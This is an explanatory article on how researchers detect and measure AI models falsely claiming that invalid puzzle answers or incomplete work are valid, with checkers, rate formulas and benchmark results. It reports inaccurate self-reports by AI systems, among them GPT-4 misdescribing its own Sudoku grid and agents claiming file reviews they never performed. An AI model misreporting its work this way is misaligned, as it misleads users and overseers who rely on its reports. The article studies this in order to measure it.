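# False claims of validity in AI models' answers to constraint puzzles

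## What is a false claim of validity, and why look for it in puzzles?

A false claim of validity is a statement by an AI model that its answer obeys the rules of a task when the answer breaks at least one of them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually add commentary to an answer, such as a line about the method or a remark that every condition holds. Readers can't quickly test this commentary for most questions, but a short program can test it for a Sudoku, a timetable or a logic formula. Such tasks are therefore convenient for studying how accurately models report on their own work.

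Chu-Carroll, Beck and colleagues (2024) report an early example in *Beyond LLMs*, a paper from the company Elemental Cognition. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4, then a leading model, for a valid 16×16 Sudoku grid, in which sixteen symbols (0 to 9 and A to F) must each appear once in every row, column and 4×4 box. GPT-4 explained the rules correctly, printed a grid, and wrote that column 0 contained every symbol exactly once. In fact, column 0 held only 0, 4, 8 and C, each more than once.

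GPT-4's grid was wrong, and so was its claim that the grid satisfied the rules. These are separate errors, because GPT-4 could have printed the same grid and said that it did not satisfy the rules. Research on puzzles has mostly counted wrong answers. For instance, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine families of puzzle and scored them on whether a program accepted their answers. The paper lists "confident errors", meaning fluent but invalid solutions, among the ways models fail, so the problem did not end with GPT-4. But an accuracy score alone cannot show how often a model claimed that an invalid answer was valid.

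### What a checker does

A constraint puzzle is a task whose answer must satisfy a stated list of rules. An answer that breaks any rule is invalid. A checker is a program that decides, without a language model, whether an answer is valid.

A 4×4 Sudoku shows the procedure in full. The solver must place the digits 1 to 4 so that each digit appears once in every row, column and 2×2 box, and must leave the given digits alone. Here is a puzzle, with dots for empty cells, and a proposed answer:

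```
puzzle         answer
1 . | . .      1 2 | 3 4
. . | . 2      3 4 | 1 2
----+----      ----+----
. . | 4 .      2 1 | 4 3
. 3 | . .      4 3 | 1 2
```

The checker finds that all four rows and all four boxes contain 1, 2, 3 and 4, and that the answer keeps all four given digits. The first two columns also pass, but the third reads 3, 1, 4, 1, with two 1s and no 2, and the fourth reads 4, 2, 3, 2, with two 2s and no 1. The answer is therefore invalid, although it passes fourteen of the sixteen tests. Checking only the rows and boxes would have missed the error. Swapping the last two digits of the bottom row fixes it. The given digits also need to be tested, because a model can print a valid Sudoku grid that solves a different puzzle.

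Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of finding true or false values for variables that make a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, and each clause is a set of literals, which are variables or their negations. The checker accepts an assignment if every clause has at least one true literal. Utsho and colleagues give an example with two clauses, "x₁ or not x₂" and "x₂ or x₃". If x₁ is true and the other two variables are false, the first clause holds but the second has no true literal, so the checker rejects the assignment. Making x₃ true as well satisfies both clauses.

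In a tiling puzzle, pieces of permitted shapes must fill a board. The checker counts how many pieces lie on each cell. Every count must be exactly one, since zero means a gap and two means an overlap, and no piece may extend past the edge. For a work schedule, the checker compares the hours of any two jobs that need the same worker or machine and rejects the schedule if they overlap. It then checks that each ordering rule is met, with the earlier job ending before the later one starts. If an electrician is booked for one flat from 9 to 11 and another from 10 to 12, that overlap alone makes the schedule fail.

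A checker is only as good as the rules its programmer wrote, but applying those rules takes no taste or judgement, unlike grading an essay. Researchers can also generate fresh puzzles without limit, so a model is less likely to have seen the answer in training. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) makes this point about its own choice of tasks. Finally, the prompt contains everything needed to judge an answer. When a model misreports a column of its own grid, the column is there in its context, so the error can't be explained by a missing fact, as a wrong historical date might be.

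### Easy to check, hard to solve

For all four kinds of puzzle, checking a solution is quick, but finding one can take very long. Computer scientists place such problems in a class called NP, where a program can check a proposed solution in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. SAT and Sudoku (on grids of any size) are also NP-complete, so a fast general method for either would give a fast method for every problem in NP, but nobody has found one. *Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) estimates that checking an n×n Sudoku takes on the order of n² steps, roughly one per cell, while finding a solution may take a search that grows exponentially.

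Random SAT formulas with three literals per clause are hardest at about 4.26 clauses per variable, so a hard formula with 100 variables has about 426 clauses. There are about 10³⁰ ways to assign the variables, but a program can check any one of them by looking up at most 1,278 literals. "Hard" here refers to how the work grows as puzzles get larger. An ordinary 9×9 Sudoku is easy for a good program, and Kong and colleagues cite a solver that takes about three millionths of a second per puzzle.

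If checking is easier than solving for language models too, a model that cannot solve a puzzle should at least notice that it has failed. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that checking is easier. It models reasoning as a path through a graph whose edges are valid inferences from one intermediate conclusion to the next. Generating a solution requires searching for a whole path from start to goal, while verifying one only requires confirming that each step on a given path is an edge in the graph.

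Stechly and colleagues doubt that the complexity argument applies to language models. Their checker for graph colouring (give every point of a network a colour so that no two linked points match) is a single Python loop that compares the colours at the ends of each link. But the theorem is about programs that run such a loop. If a language model instead does something closer to approximate retrieval, producing text that resembles what usually follows similar text, then the number of steps in the best algorithm is a poor guide to how well the model will do. Kong and colleagues add that self-verification, a model's judgement of whether its own answer is correct, is circular because the model checks its answer with the same learned heuristics that produced the error.

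The circularity charge is slightly too strong as a general argument, because checking a finished grid is a different computation from filling it in and could succeed where the first one failed. But the theory gives no reason to expect that it will. A full check of a 16×16 grid covers 48 rows, columns and boxes of sixteen cells each, or 768 readings. One conflict is enough to reject the grid, but accepting it soundly requires finding all 48 groups correct. A model can write "every column contains each symbol once" without having done any of the readings.

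In 2024, Chu-Carroll and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could check plans. They gave it the rules for three planning tasks and invalid plans it had produced, and asked whether the plans were valid. GPT-4 recognised 75% of 20 invalid travel itineraries, 42% of 36 invalid degree plans, and 2% of 47 invalid staffing plans. Even for the itineraries, it usually misidentified which rule was broken. The researchers' company sells a competing system, and because every plan was invalid, the test did not measure how often GPT-4 would reject a valid one. Even so, the staffing result suggests that a model's ability to check plans can't be taken for granted.

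### What a model can say after an attempt

After working on a puzzle, a model can claim success, admit failure, give an answer without comment, or say that the puzzle has no solution. The checker's verdict on the answer determines how to classify each of the first three.

| The model's statement | The checker accepts the answer | The checker rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "This satisfies all the rules" | True claim | False success claim |
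| "I could not solve this" | Mistaken admission | Failure disclosure |
| No comment | Unannounced success | Silent failure |

A silent failure (the bottom right cell) can mislead as effectively as a false claim, because a person who asks for a solved Sudoku and gets a bare grid will probably take it as a solution. But the two behaviours are different, and researchers who count them together cannot tell whether a model has stopped claiming that its invalid answers are valid or has only stopped commenting on them. The false claim rate is the share of invalid answers that come with an explicit false claim of success.

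A claim that no solution exists does not fit in the table, because it gives the checker no answer to test. One valid answer from any source refutes it. Confirming it requires a proof that every possible answer fails, which is a different kind of certificate (supporting evidence that a checker can test).

### Wrong answers, confabulations, overconfidence and lies

The words people use for models' false statements imply different explanations for those statements. A checker can support some of these explanations but not others.

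A wrong answer is the simplest case, because a checker can show that the grid breaks a rule. To establish a false success claim, a researcher must also read what the model wrote about its answer. Neither step requires assumptions about what happens inside the model.

A confabulation, as the word is used here, is a made-up detail stated as fact, such as a rule the puzzle does not have or a check that never took place. The term comes from clinical psychology, where it describes patients who fill a gap in memory with a false story without meaning to deceive. *Confabulation* (2024) explains that some writers prefer it to "hallucination" because it does not imply that a model perceives things or acts with malice. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the word more narrowly, for confident errors that persist however the question is rephrased. They take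 this persistence as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge or cannot reach it. A program can expose some confabulations in the broader sense, such as GPT-4's remark about column 0, which can be refuted by counting the symbols. "I have verified each column" is harder to check because it describes a process, and the finished grid does not show whether that process took place.

Overconfidence is a mismatch between how sure a model sounds and how often it is right, so it can be detected only across many answers. A model that gives a wrong answer a 90% chance of being right may still be perfectly calibrated, because it should be wrong one time in ten at that confidence. To measure overconfidence, a researcher needs the model's stated confidence as well as the checker's record of which answers were right. Kim and colleagues found that the literature often blurs the distinction between hallucination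 and expressed uncertainty. Of the 24 authors they surveyed, 23 thought the two should be kept apart, but only four said their own papers had done so.

A lie requires more than a false claim. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's own belief, with the intent that the listener accept it as true. The test therefore compares what a model says under pressure to say something false with its answers to separate, neutral questions. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the test records that the model has no belief on the matter. The distinction matters in practice because, across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60). *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) also links lying to knowing the true answer and having an incentive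 to say otherwise.

A checker cannot establish that a false claim is a lie, because it only compares an answer with the rules, and a lie must contradict what the speaker believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty operationally undefined where researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model assesses to be true. Puzzles make the difficulty worse in one respect. A model may have stored the capital of France, but it cannot have stored whether a grid it has just written is valid, and until something in its processing amounts to a check, there may be no belief for the claim to contradict. Evidence of a lie would have to come from another source, such as a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to predict from a model's internal activations whether an answer is right. Chu-Carroll and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 misdescribed its grid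 to keep its explanation coherent, but this motive is a guess, since the transcript shows only the misdescription.

### Three training methods

What a model says about its answers depends heavily on how developers trained it, and three methods matter most here. One is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies. A model that has only been trained on raw text just continues the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these techniques (Lambert, 2025), gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and may continue with a list of similar questions. Fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and replies teaches the model to answer. For puzzles, the examples might be Sudokus with worked solutions. The model learns to reproduce the whole reply, so if the examples end with a statement that the grid is correct, it learns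 to imitate that statement too.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), named in *Tulu 3* (2024), trains a model by rewarding its own good attempts. Earlier practice was to score replies with a reward model, a second network trained to predict which reply people would prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a program that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero for anything else. When the plain form of the method is applied to Sudoku, the program checks only the grid, so an invalid grid receives zero whether the model admits the failure or falsely claims success.

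Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a common way to use such rewards to change the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, at first with rewards from a learned reward model. The algorithm samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. For example, if a model makes eight attempts at one Sudoku and two are valid, with a reward of 1 for each valid attempt and 0 for the rest, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each valid attempt then scores about +1.73 and each invalid one about −0.58. Training makes the text of attempts with positive scores more likely and the text of those with negative scores less likely, with a limit on the size of each step and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. The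 score applies to every token (word or piece of a word) in the attempt, including any sentence about whether the answer is right. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the rewards do not change the model.

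## How is the rate of false claims measured?

To measure false claims, researchers record the checker's verdict on each answer and what the model said about that answer, then count how often each combination occurs. In the invented example below, a model attempts 200 puzzles and gives 120 valid answers and 80 invalid ones.

| The model's statement | Valid answers | Invalid answers |
|---|---|---|
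| Claims success | 108 | 44 |
| Admits failure | 0 | 12 |
| No comment | 12 | 24 |
| Total | 120 | 80 |

The main rates are all ratios of these counts, and they differ mostly in what they divide by.

| Rate | Formula | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim rate | false claims ÷ invalid answers | 44/80 = 55% | When the model fails, how often does it claim success? |
| Disclosure rate | admissions ÷ invalid answers | 12/80 = 15% | When it fails, how often does it say so? |
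| Silent failure rate | uncommented invalid answers ÷ invalid answers | 24/80 = 30% | When it fails, how often does it say nothing either way? |
| False claims per attempt | false claims ÷ all attempts | 44/200 = 22% | How often does a new puzzle lead to a false claim? |
| False share of claims | false claims ÷ all success claims | 44/152 = 29% | When the model claims success, how often is it wrong? |

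Someone who has just read "this grid is valid" needs the false share of claims, while someone studying how a model reports its failures needs the false claim rate. The number of false claims per attempt equals the false claim rate times the failure rate (0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22), so it can fall without any change in how the model reports failures. For example, if further training halves the invalid answers in 200 attempts from 80 to 40, and the model claims success on 22 of them, false claims per attempt drop to 11%. If the model still claims success on 90% of its valid answers, the false share of claims drops to about 13%, while the false claim rate stays at 55%.

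It also helps to compare the false claim rate with the claim rate on valid answers, which is 90% here. A model that ended every reply with "this satisfies all the rules" would score 100% on both, and its claims would not help readers tell which answers were valid.

The choice of denominator affects real results too. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked coding agents (models that work with tools such as a file reader) to review collections of files, then checked the tool-call logs to see which files each agent had opened. An incomplete review in this study corresponds to an invalid answer to a puzzle. In one experiment, agents that had to delegate work to subagents falsely claimed a complete review in 16.3% of runs, against 34.5% for agents that had to work alone. Most of that difference arose because the delegating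 agents left fewer reviews incomplete, 195 out of 600 compared with 342 out of 600. Among the incomplete reviews, the rate of false claims was 50.3% for agents that delegated and 60.5% for agents that worked alone.

Overall agreement between a model's claims and the checker's verdicts can hide false claims even more, because it also counts every accurate report of success. Suppose a model solves 990 of 1,000 puzzles and reports each success correctly. Of its ten failures, it reports six as successes and four as failures. Its reports match the checker's verdicts in 99.4% of cases, but its false claim rate, the share of failures reported as successes, is 60%.

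### Ways of obtaining the claim

Researchers can read what a model says about its answer without asking whether the answer is valid. This is what a user would see, and it avoids nudging the model to look again. But many replies contain no comment on the answer, and the share that do depends strongly on the prompt, so a disclosure rate describes a model and a prompt together. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must combine four given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. The open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct admitted about 64% of its failures when instructed to report them, and none without that instruction.

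A forced verdict ("Is your answer valid, yes or no?") removes the silent cases. The share of invalid answers that the model then accepts is its false acceptance rate. This rate measures self-verification and can differ a lot from the false claim rate. In the invented example, the model would have to answer yes or no for each of the 24 silent failures. If it did not change its other statements, its false acceptance rate could be from 55% to 85%, depending on those 24 verdicts.

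A model can also reject a wrong answer by luck, so *When Verification Fails* (2026) credits a rejection only if the model's reasoning identifies the actual error. On 198 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the verifying model rejected 75 of 129 wrong answers but found the actual error in only 19. Scoring only its yes-or-no verdicts would have put its success rate at 58% instead of 15%.

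Asking a model for a numerical confidence gives more detail. *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (Pan, Zhou and Hu, 2026) tested three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters on a word game that ranks each guess by its similarity to a hidden word. The models proposed words and stated the probability that a guess would rank in the top 100. Their average stated probabilities were 48%, 75% and 68%, while their success rates were 10%, 12% and 7%.

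These numbers show poor calibration, meaning that stated probabilities do not match observed frequencies. To compute expected calibration error, a common measure of calibration, researchers sort predictions into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Discrimination is a separate property, the degree to which a model gives higher confidence to its better answers. Researchers often measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the word game, Gemma-4 12B had the best discrimination (a median AUROC of 0.72) and the worst calibration. A model can therefore be useful for picking out the answers most likely to be right even if its percentages are far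 too high.

To convert a model's confidence into a claim that its answer is valid, a researcher must choose a cut-off, such as 50% or 90%, and the false claim rate depends on that choice. No cut-off works well if right and wrong answers receive the same numbers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports this problem in models trained with RLVR, whose stated confidences clustered on a few values shared by correct and incorrect answers.

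A self-reported score is the model's own estimate of how much of the task it completed. In *AgentTime* (2026), coding agents estimated their results on a programming benchmark whose tests they could not see. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 percentage points on average, and gave high scores even to failed tasks. Claude Opus 5, however, usually underrated itself by more than 10 points when asked in a separate turn.

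For a puzzle, the score might be the share of rules satisfied, but an answer with a nearly perfect score is still invalid. The faulty 4×4 Sudoku shown earlier passes 14 of 16 tests. A model that gave its score as 14 out of 16 would be correct and would have disclosed that its answer was invalid.

### Does a bare answer count as a claim?

Readers will probably take a bare grid as a solution, so an invalid one could count as an implied false claim. But a model may print a grid only because the required format allows nothing else. Feng and colleagues give an example of a silent failure in which the model tries several expressions, writes "No" after each, and then submits another wrong one, which is hard to read as a confident assertion.

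A bare grid counts as a claim of validity if the prompt tells the model to give a grid only when every rule holds and otherwise to write "not solved", but not if the prompt asks for a best attempt. Most prompts include neither instruction, so it is safest to count silent failures separately. In the invented example, adding them would raise the false claim rate from 55% to 85%.

Counting unmentioned gaps as misleading, along with explicit false claims, can reverse a comparison between models. Among the incomplete reviews that Smyth and colleagues studied, Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed full coverage in 9.8% and Claude Opus 5 in 59.0%. Grok-4.6 left the gap unmentioned in another 65.9%, while Opus 5 never did, so the total share of misleading reviews was 75.6% for Grok-4.6 and 59.0% for Opus 5. In the delegation experiment, agents that delegated made explicit false claims in a smaller share of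 incomplete reviews, but a larger share of their incomplete reviews were misleading (93.8% against 80.7%) because more agents did not mention the gap.

It is also hard to separate explicit claims from implied ones. In "Here is the solved grid", for example, only the word "solved" claims that the answer is valid. Smyth and colleagues had a language model label the agents' reports eight times for each of 774 incomplete reviews. It gave the same label every time for 91% of them. Of the 69 reviews with mixed labels, 43 were on the border between an explicit claim and an omission.

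Changing the definition can have an even larger effect. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes 24 test environments in which GPT-5 could act deceptively. After Apollo adopted a stricter definition of deception for one of them, an impossible coding task, the measured deception rate for that task fell from 57% to 2.1%. That revision alone would lower a simple average over the 24 environments by about 2.3 percentage points, and GPT-5's average after the revision was 2.46%. The post doesn't spell out either definition, so readers cannot judge which behaviour the stricter one excluded. Publishing the labelling rule with some borderline examples would avoid this problem.

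### Classifying statements and auditing the classifier

Researchers have thousands of replies to label, so they usually rely on a program or a second language model. Feng and colleagues' main detector is a keyword search that scans the model's reasoning for phrases such as "unable to find", "closest" and "give up", and counts a match as an admission of failure. They fixed the list of phrases before the training runs they wanted to compare. They counted only attempts that had ended and failed, and treated a badly formatted answer without an admission as a non-disclosure.

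They call this detector conservative, since it misses admissions in other words. As a check, they built broader versions that accept paraphrases and search the last 250 characters of the reasoning for any concession. They also compared the detectors' labels with those of human readers:

- A person labelled 97 endings, and the detector agreed on 80 of them (82.5%). It never reported an admission where the person saw none.
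- In a blind re-reading of 48 endings from runs with low, middling and high disclosure, human and automatic labels agreed on 44. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 0.97.
- A second person's labels matched on 39 of 40 endings, for a kappa of 0.95.

Two language models that labelled endings independently also agreed well with each other (0.82), but this does not show that either agreed with people. The repeated runs by Smyth and colleagues do not show agreement with people either, since a judge can make the same mistake in all eight runs.

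A separate classifier sorted the endings into admissions, silent failures and false success claims. Feng and colleagues tested it on 4,010 answers that the checker had accepted, where an admission of failure should be rare. The classifier reported an admission in 62 of them, a false-alarm rate of 1.5% overall and at most 5.2% in any training run. This test is easy to run because the checker supplies the correct labels, but it doesn't measure how many real admissions the classifier misses.

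Missed admissions can distort results badly. For eight trained versions of the 32-billion-parameter model, the keyword detector gave disclosure rates from 6% to 63%, while estimates calibrated against blind readings ranged from 17% to 100%. Researchers also can't count every failed answer without an admission as a false claim. In the 1.5-billion-parameter models that Feng and colleagues trained, about a third of such answers made no claim of validity either.

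If a classifier's error rates are known, a researcher can correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard formula:

```
corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
```

Sensitivity is the share of false claims that the classifier detects, and specificity is the share of other replies that it does not flag. If the 55% in the invented example came from a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the corrected rate is (0.55 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1), or about 42%. The interval must also allow for uncertainty about sensitivity and specificity. With 100 hand-labelled examples of each kind of reply, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% interval of roughly 20% to 61%, which is so wide that the correction is a poor substitute for a good classifier.

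The classifier's error rates may also differ from one model to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises researchers to justify any use of shared error rates across models. This matters especially in studies of training, because training can change a model's phrasing. If a model stops writing "unable to find" and starts writing "this misses the target by two", a keyword detector will register less disclosure even though only the wording has changed. Researchers should audit the classifier again on replies from the trained model.

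### Measuring confabulation

A false success claim often comes with made-up details, and a program can count some of them. In graph colouring, it can compare every link a model mentions with the links in the puzzle. If the model mentions 25 links and three do not exist, 12% of the links it mentions are invented. Dividing by the number of links mentioned is better than dividing by the number of replies, because a longer explanation has more room for mistakes. The same method works for invented rules, although someone must first match the model's wording to the official list of rules.

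Stated checks need to be tested for whether each statement is true and whether it concerns the submitted answer. Feng and colleagues quote a Countdown reply that gives the check "18 - 5 = 13, 13 - 3 = 10" and then submits 18 − 5 − 3 + 5, which equals 15. Both calculations are correct, but they belong to a different expression. Smyth and colleagues saw a similar problem when agents reviewed flawed mathematical proofs. Agents that approved a proof restated the faulty step in its correct form without noting the change.

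A researcher needs a record of what the model did to show that it never performed a check. One agent in the same study claimed to have read all 240 proofs, but according to the log it had opened only one. When a model solves a puzzle without tools, the only record is its written reasoning, and the model might have performed a check internally without writing it down.

Semantic entropy is a more general measure that needs neither a checker nor a log. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines confabulations as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Kim and colleagues use the word in nearly the opposite sense, for claims that persist however the question is rephrased.

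The semantic entropy method samples several answers to one question, usually ten, and groups those with the same meaning, so that any two answers in a group imply each other. It then computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each group. In the simplest version, p is the group's share of the samples. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, while groups of five, three and two give about 1.03. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings.

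Semantic entropy works better for puzzles with only one solution. A proper Sudoku has one, so if samples disagree, at least some are wrong. But a SAT formula may have thousands of satisfying assignments, and ten samples that each gave a different valid one would produce the highest possible entropy. For such a formula, a researcher would instead need to ask the model repeatedly whether one fixed assignment satisfies it.

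Semantic entropy also misses errors that a model repeats consistently, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested this limit on trivia and science questions, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Semantic entropy detected other errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but self-consistent errors with only 0.36 to 0.54, around chance or worse. Some drop was inevitable because the researchers had selected these errors for their agreement. More worryingly, self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common in larger models, while other errors declined. Similarly, a model that says "all constraints are satisfied" after every answer has zero entropy on that statement, however often it is false.

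### A minimal protocol

A small study can avoid most of these problems by following six steps.

1. Generate new puzzles that have solutions, at a difficulty where the model fails fairly often. Choose them before looking at what the model says about its answers.
2. Fix the prompt and publish it, including any instruction to report failure. Save the full reply before asking for a verdict or a confidence.
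3. Run the checker on every answer. Count unreadable and unfinished answers separately.
4. Label every reply as a claim of success, an admission or no comment, using written definitions. Hide the checker's verdict from whoever or whatever does the labelling.
5. Ask a person to label a random sample from each category, for each model, without seeing the automatic labels. Publish the misses and false alarms.
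6. Publish the full table of counts, then the rates with confidence intervals.

The choice of puzzles can bias the result. Feng and colleagues built their main test from puzzles on which the starting model had admitted failure, so they had to repeat the analysis on all 100 puzzles in the original set to show that this choice had not produced their result.

For the intervals, the Wilson formula, which Smyth and colleagues also use, works well even for small samples and extreme rates:

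```
(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)
```

Here p is the measured rate, n is the denominator, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 44 false claims among 80 invalid answers, the interval runs from 44% to 65%. For two false claims among 60 invalid answers, it runs from about 1% to 11%.

The sample size for a false claim rate is the number of invalid answers. For a rate near 50%, an interval of plus or minus five percentage points requires about 385 invalid answers. A model that fails 40% of the time would need about 960 puzzles to produce that many, and one that fails 5% of the time would need about 7,700. With harder puzzles, a strong model produces enough failures in fewer attempts, but the difficulty may also change the false claim rate, so a comparison should report results at each level of difficulty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the rate from 55% to 45%,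 a study needs about 390 invalid answers from each model.

These calculations assume independent answers. Feng and colleagues' main test has 480 replies per model, but these are 24 attempts at each of 20 puzzles. An interval that treated them as 480 separate puzzles would usually be too narrow. One remedy is to repeatedly resample whole puzzles, with all their replies, and recalculate the rate each time. Conclusions about a training method also require several training runs, because one trained model is only a single observation of the method. When Feng and colleagues repeated the same training 20 times, the models' disclosure rates ranged from 26% to 90%.

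## How often do models present invalid answers as correct?

Models often present invalid answers as correct, but the most precise measurements of how often they do so come from tasks other than puzzles. In a 2025 test on Sudoku variants, the models' most common failure was confidently presenting a wrong grid. In a 2026 test on file reviews, agents that had skipped files reported a complete review 53% of the time and disclosed the gap 20% of the time. Two benchmarks on scheduling and packing count answers that break the rules, but not how often models present those answers as correct. Feng and colleagues did measure false claims on Countdown, though in fairly small models that they had retrained.

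### Sudoku, schedules and packings

*Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen models on 100 puzzles without tools. Twenty are difficult ordinary Sudokus, and the rest are variants with extra rules. In one common variant, the digits along an arrow must add up to the digit in the circle at its base. Seventy of the grids are 9×9, fifteen are 6×6 and fifteen are 4×4. Every puzzle has exactly one solution, so checking an answer only requires comparing it with that solution.

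The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, solved 14 puzzles when it had to give the whole grid in one reply. Eleven of these were 4×4 grids, and only two were 9×9. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their solve rates are now history. The classification of their failures is more useful here, because it takes account of what the models said. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, sorted the wrong responses into four categories:

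- Incorrect solution: the model confidently presents a wrong grid.
- Surrender: the model says that it is giving up.
- Missing information: the model wrongly says that the puzzle is incomplete.
- Claimed contradiction: the model wrongly says that the rules conflict.

A fifth category held responses without any reasoning, which gave too little to classify.

Incorrect solutions were the most common of the four kinds of failure. Surrender is a separate category, so the models presented wrong grids more often than they admitted they couldn't solve the puzzle. This ranking doesn't give the rate of false claims, because the largest of four categories could hold little more than a quarter of the failures. The category must also include wrong grids presented without comment, which fit none of the other three, so not every failure in it is a false claim of success. Seely and colleagues also don't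 describe any comparison of Haiku's labels with a person's.

The "missing information" replies are a different kind of false statement. An ordinary 9×9 Sudoku needs at least 17 given digits to have a single solution, but many variants start with an empty grid because their extra rules provide enough information to determine the solution. Some models apparently treated the empty grid as a mistake. Seely and colleagues suspect this happens because variants are rare in the training data. Such a reply is neither a claim of success nor an admission of failure, because it attributes the problem to the puzzle. A study that sorts replies only into claims of success, admissions of failure and silence would misclassify it.

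In a second version of the test, the models filled in the grid over several turns. They had to place at least one permanent digit each turn, and the game ended at the first wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none of the 6×6 grids and placed an average of 0.6 correct digits on them before its first error. The prompt asked only for valid digits, but the rules gave a model no way to pass when it was unsure. A wrong digit is therefore weak evidence that the model would make a false claim rather than admit that it was stuck.

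*ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) provides newer and broader data on schedules. It tested six models on 200 planning tasks, 20 in each of ten areas such as staff shifts, vehicle routes and project plans. Each task described a business and its rules in ordinary language and asked for the best plan, such as the cheapest. The researchers first ran Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, to confirm that every task had a valid solution and find the best one. The models had no such program and had to return their decisions in a fixed data format. A checker then tested each plan against every rule.

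The share of valid plans ranged from 44.5% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to 65.0% for GPT-5.2-pro. The share varied even more by type of task. Averaged over the six models, 71% of the shift schedules were valid, compared with 8% of the project plans. In crew assignment, which divides workers' hours among tasks, only one of 120 plans was valid. These figures include 22 replies with no readable plan, mostly because the model reached its output limit while reasoning.

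The models also reported a value for the quantity they had to optimise, such as the total cost. Tso and colleagues recalculated it from each plan and found that every model had made errors, with wrong values on between 20 of the 200 tasks (Claude Opus 4.6) and 34 (Gemini 3 Pro Preview). The median size of these errors ranged from 4% to 21%, depending on the model. Some came from confused units, such as when Gemini gave some investment returns as percentages where the task called for decimals.

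A wrong value is a false statement about a plan, but it is not a false claim that the plan is valid. For example, a model could correctly report that a hospital rota costs £4,200 even if the rota breaks the rules by sending a nurse straight from a night shift into a day shift. A model can also report the wrong value for a valid plan. On one task, GPT-5.2-pro produced a correct assignment but reported 2.3 times its true value. The published totals show that the two errors often occurred separately. Even if every wrong value had accompanied an invalid plan, each of the six models would still have returned at least 47 invalid plans with no recorded error in the value.

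Tso and colleagues did not measure whether models claimed that their plans were valid. Adding a yes-or-no field for validity to the required format would have made models judge every plan. The benchmark provides good evidence about invalid plans and one kind of misreporting, but it doesn't show how often models falsely claim that a plan is valid.

The bin-packing tasks, where the solver must assign items to containers of limited capacity, give a clear example of confabulation. The models often used containers that the task did not mention, such as one called "b2-1". The checker caught these by looking up each name. Most of the 691 violations in bin packing were of this kind, but they came from at most 88 invalid plans, because one plan can contain many invented containers. Counting violations would therefore exaggerate how many answers contained an invention.

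This kind of bin packing has no geometry, so it is only loosely related to tiling. *FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) includes a task closer to tiling, in which the solver must fit a set of polyominoes (shapes made of joined squares) into the smallest possible grid. The checker tests whether any pieces overlap or stick out of the grid, then scores valid packings by density, the share of the grid that the pieces cover. In the paper's example, a human expert reached 87% and GPT-5 reached 47%. Both packings were valid because the task permits gaps, but both would have failed as tilings.

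Mang and colleagues had GPT-5 write a program to generate the packing instead of drawing it directly. The checker ran the program and examined the resulting arrangement. Any advance claim that the packing would be valid would therefore be a prediction about the program's output, which is different from a claim that a finished board has no overlaps. The benchmark scores only the packing, so it provides no evidence about false claims about tilings.

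### Reports on other checkable work

OverclaimBench, a set of file reviews built by Smyth and colleagues, measures the false claim rate directly. It covers twelve models and five reviews, which include vetting a collection of mathematical proofs and auditing the security of a billing service. All the files in a review fit in every model's context, so no model had to skip any for lack of space. The prompts asked each agent to report how it had decided what to read.

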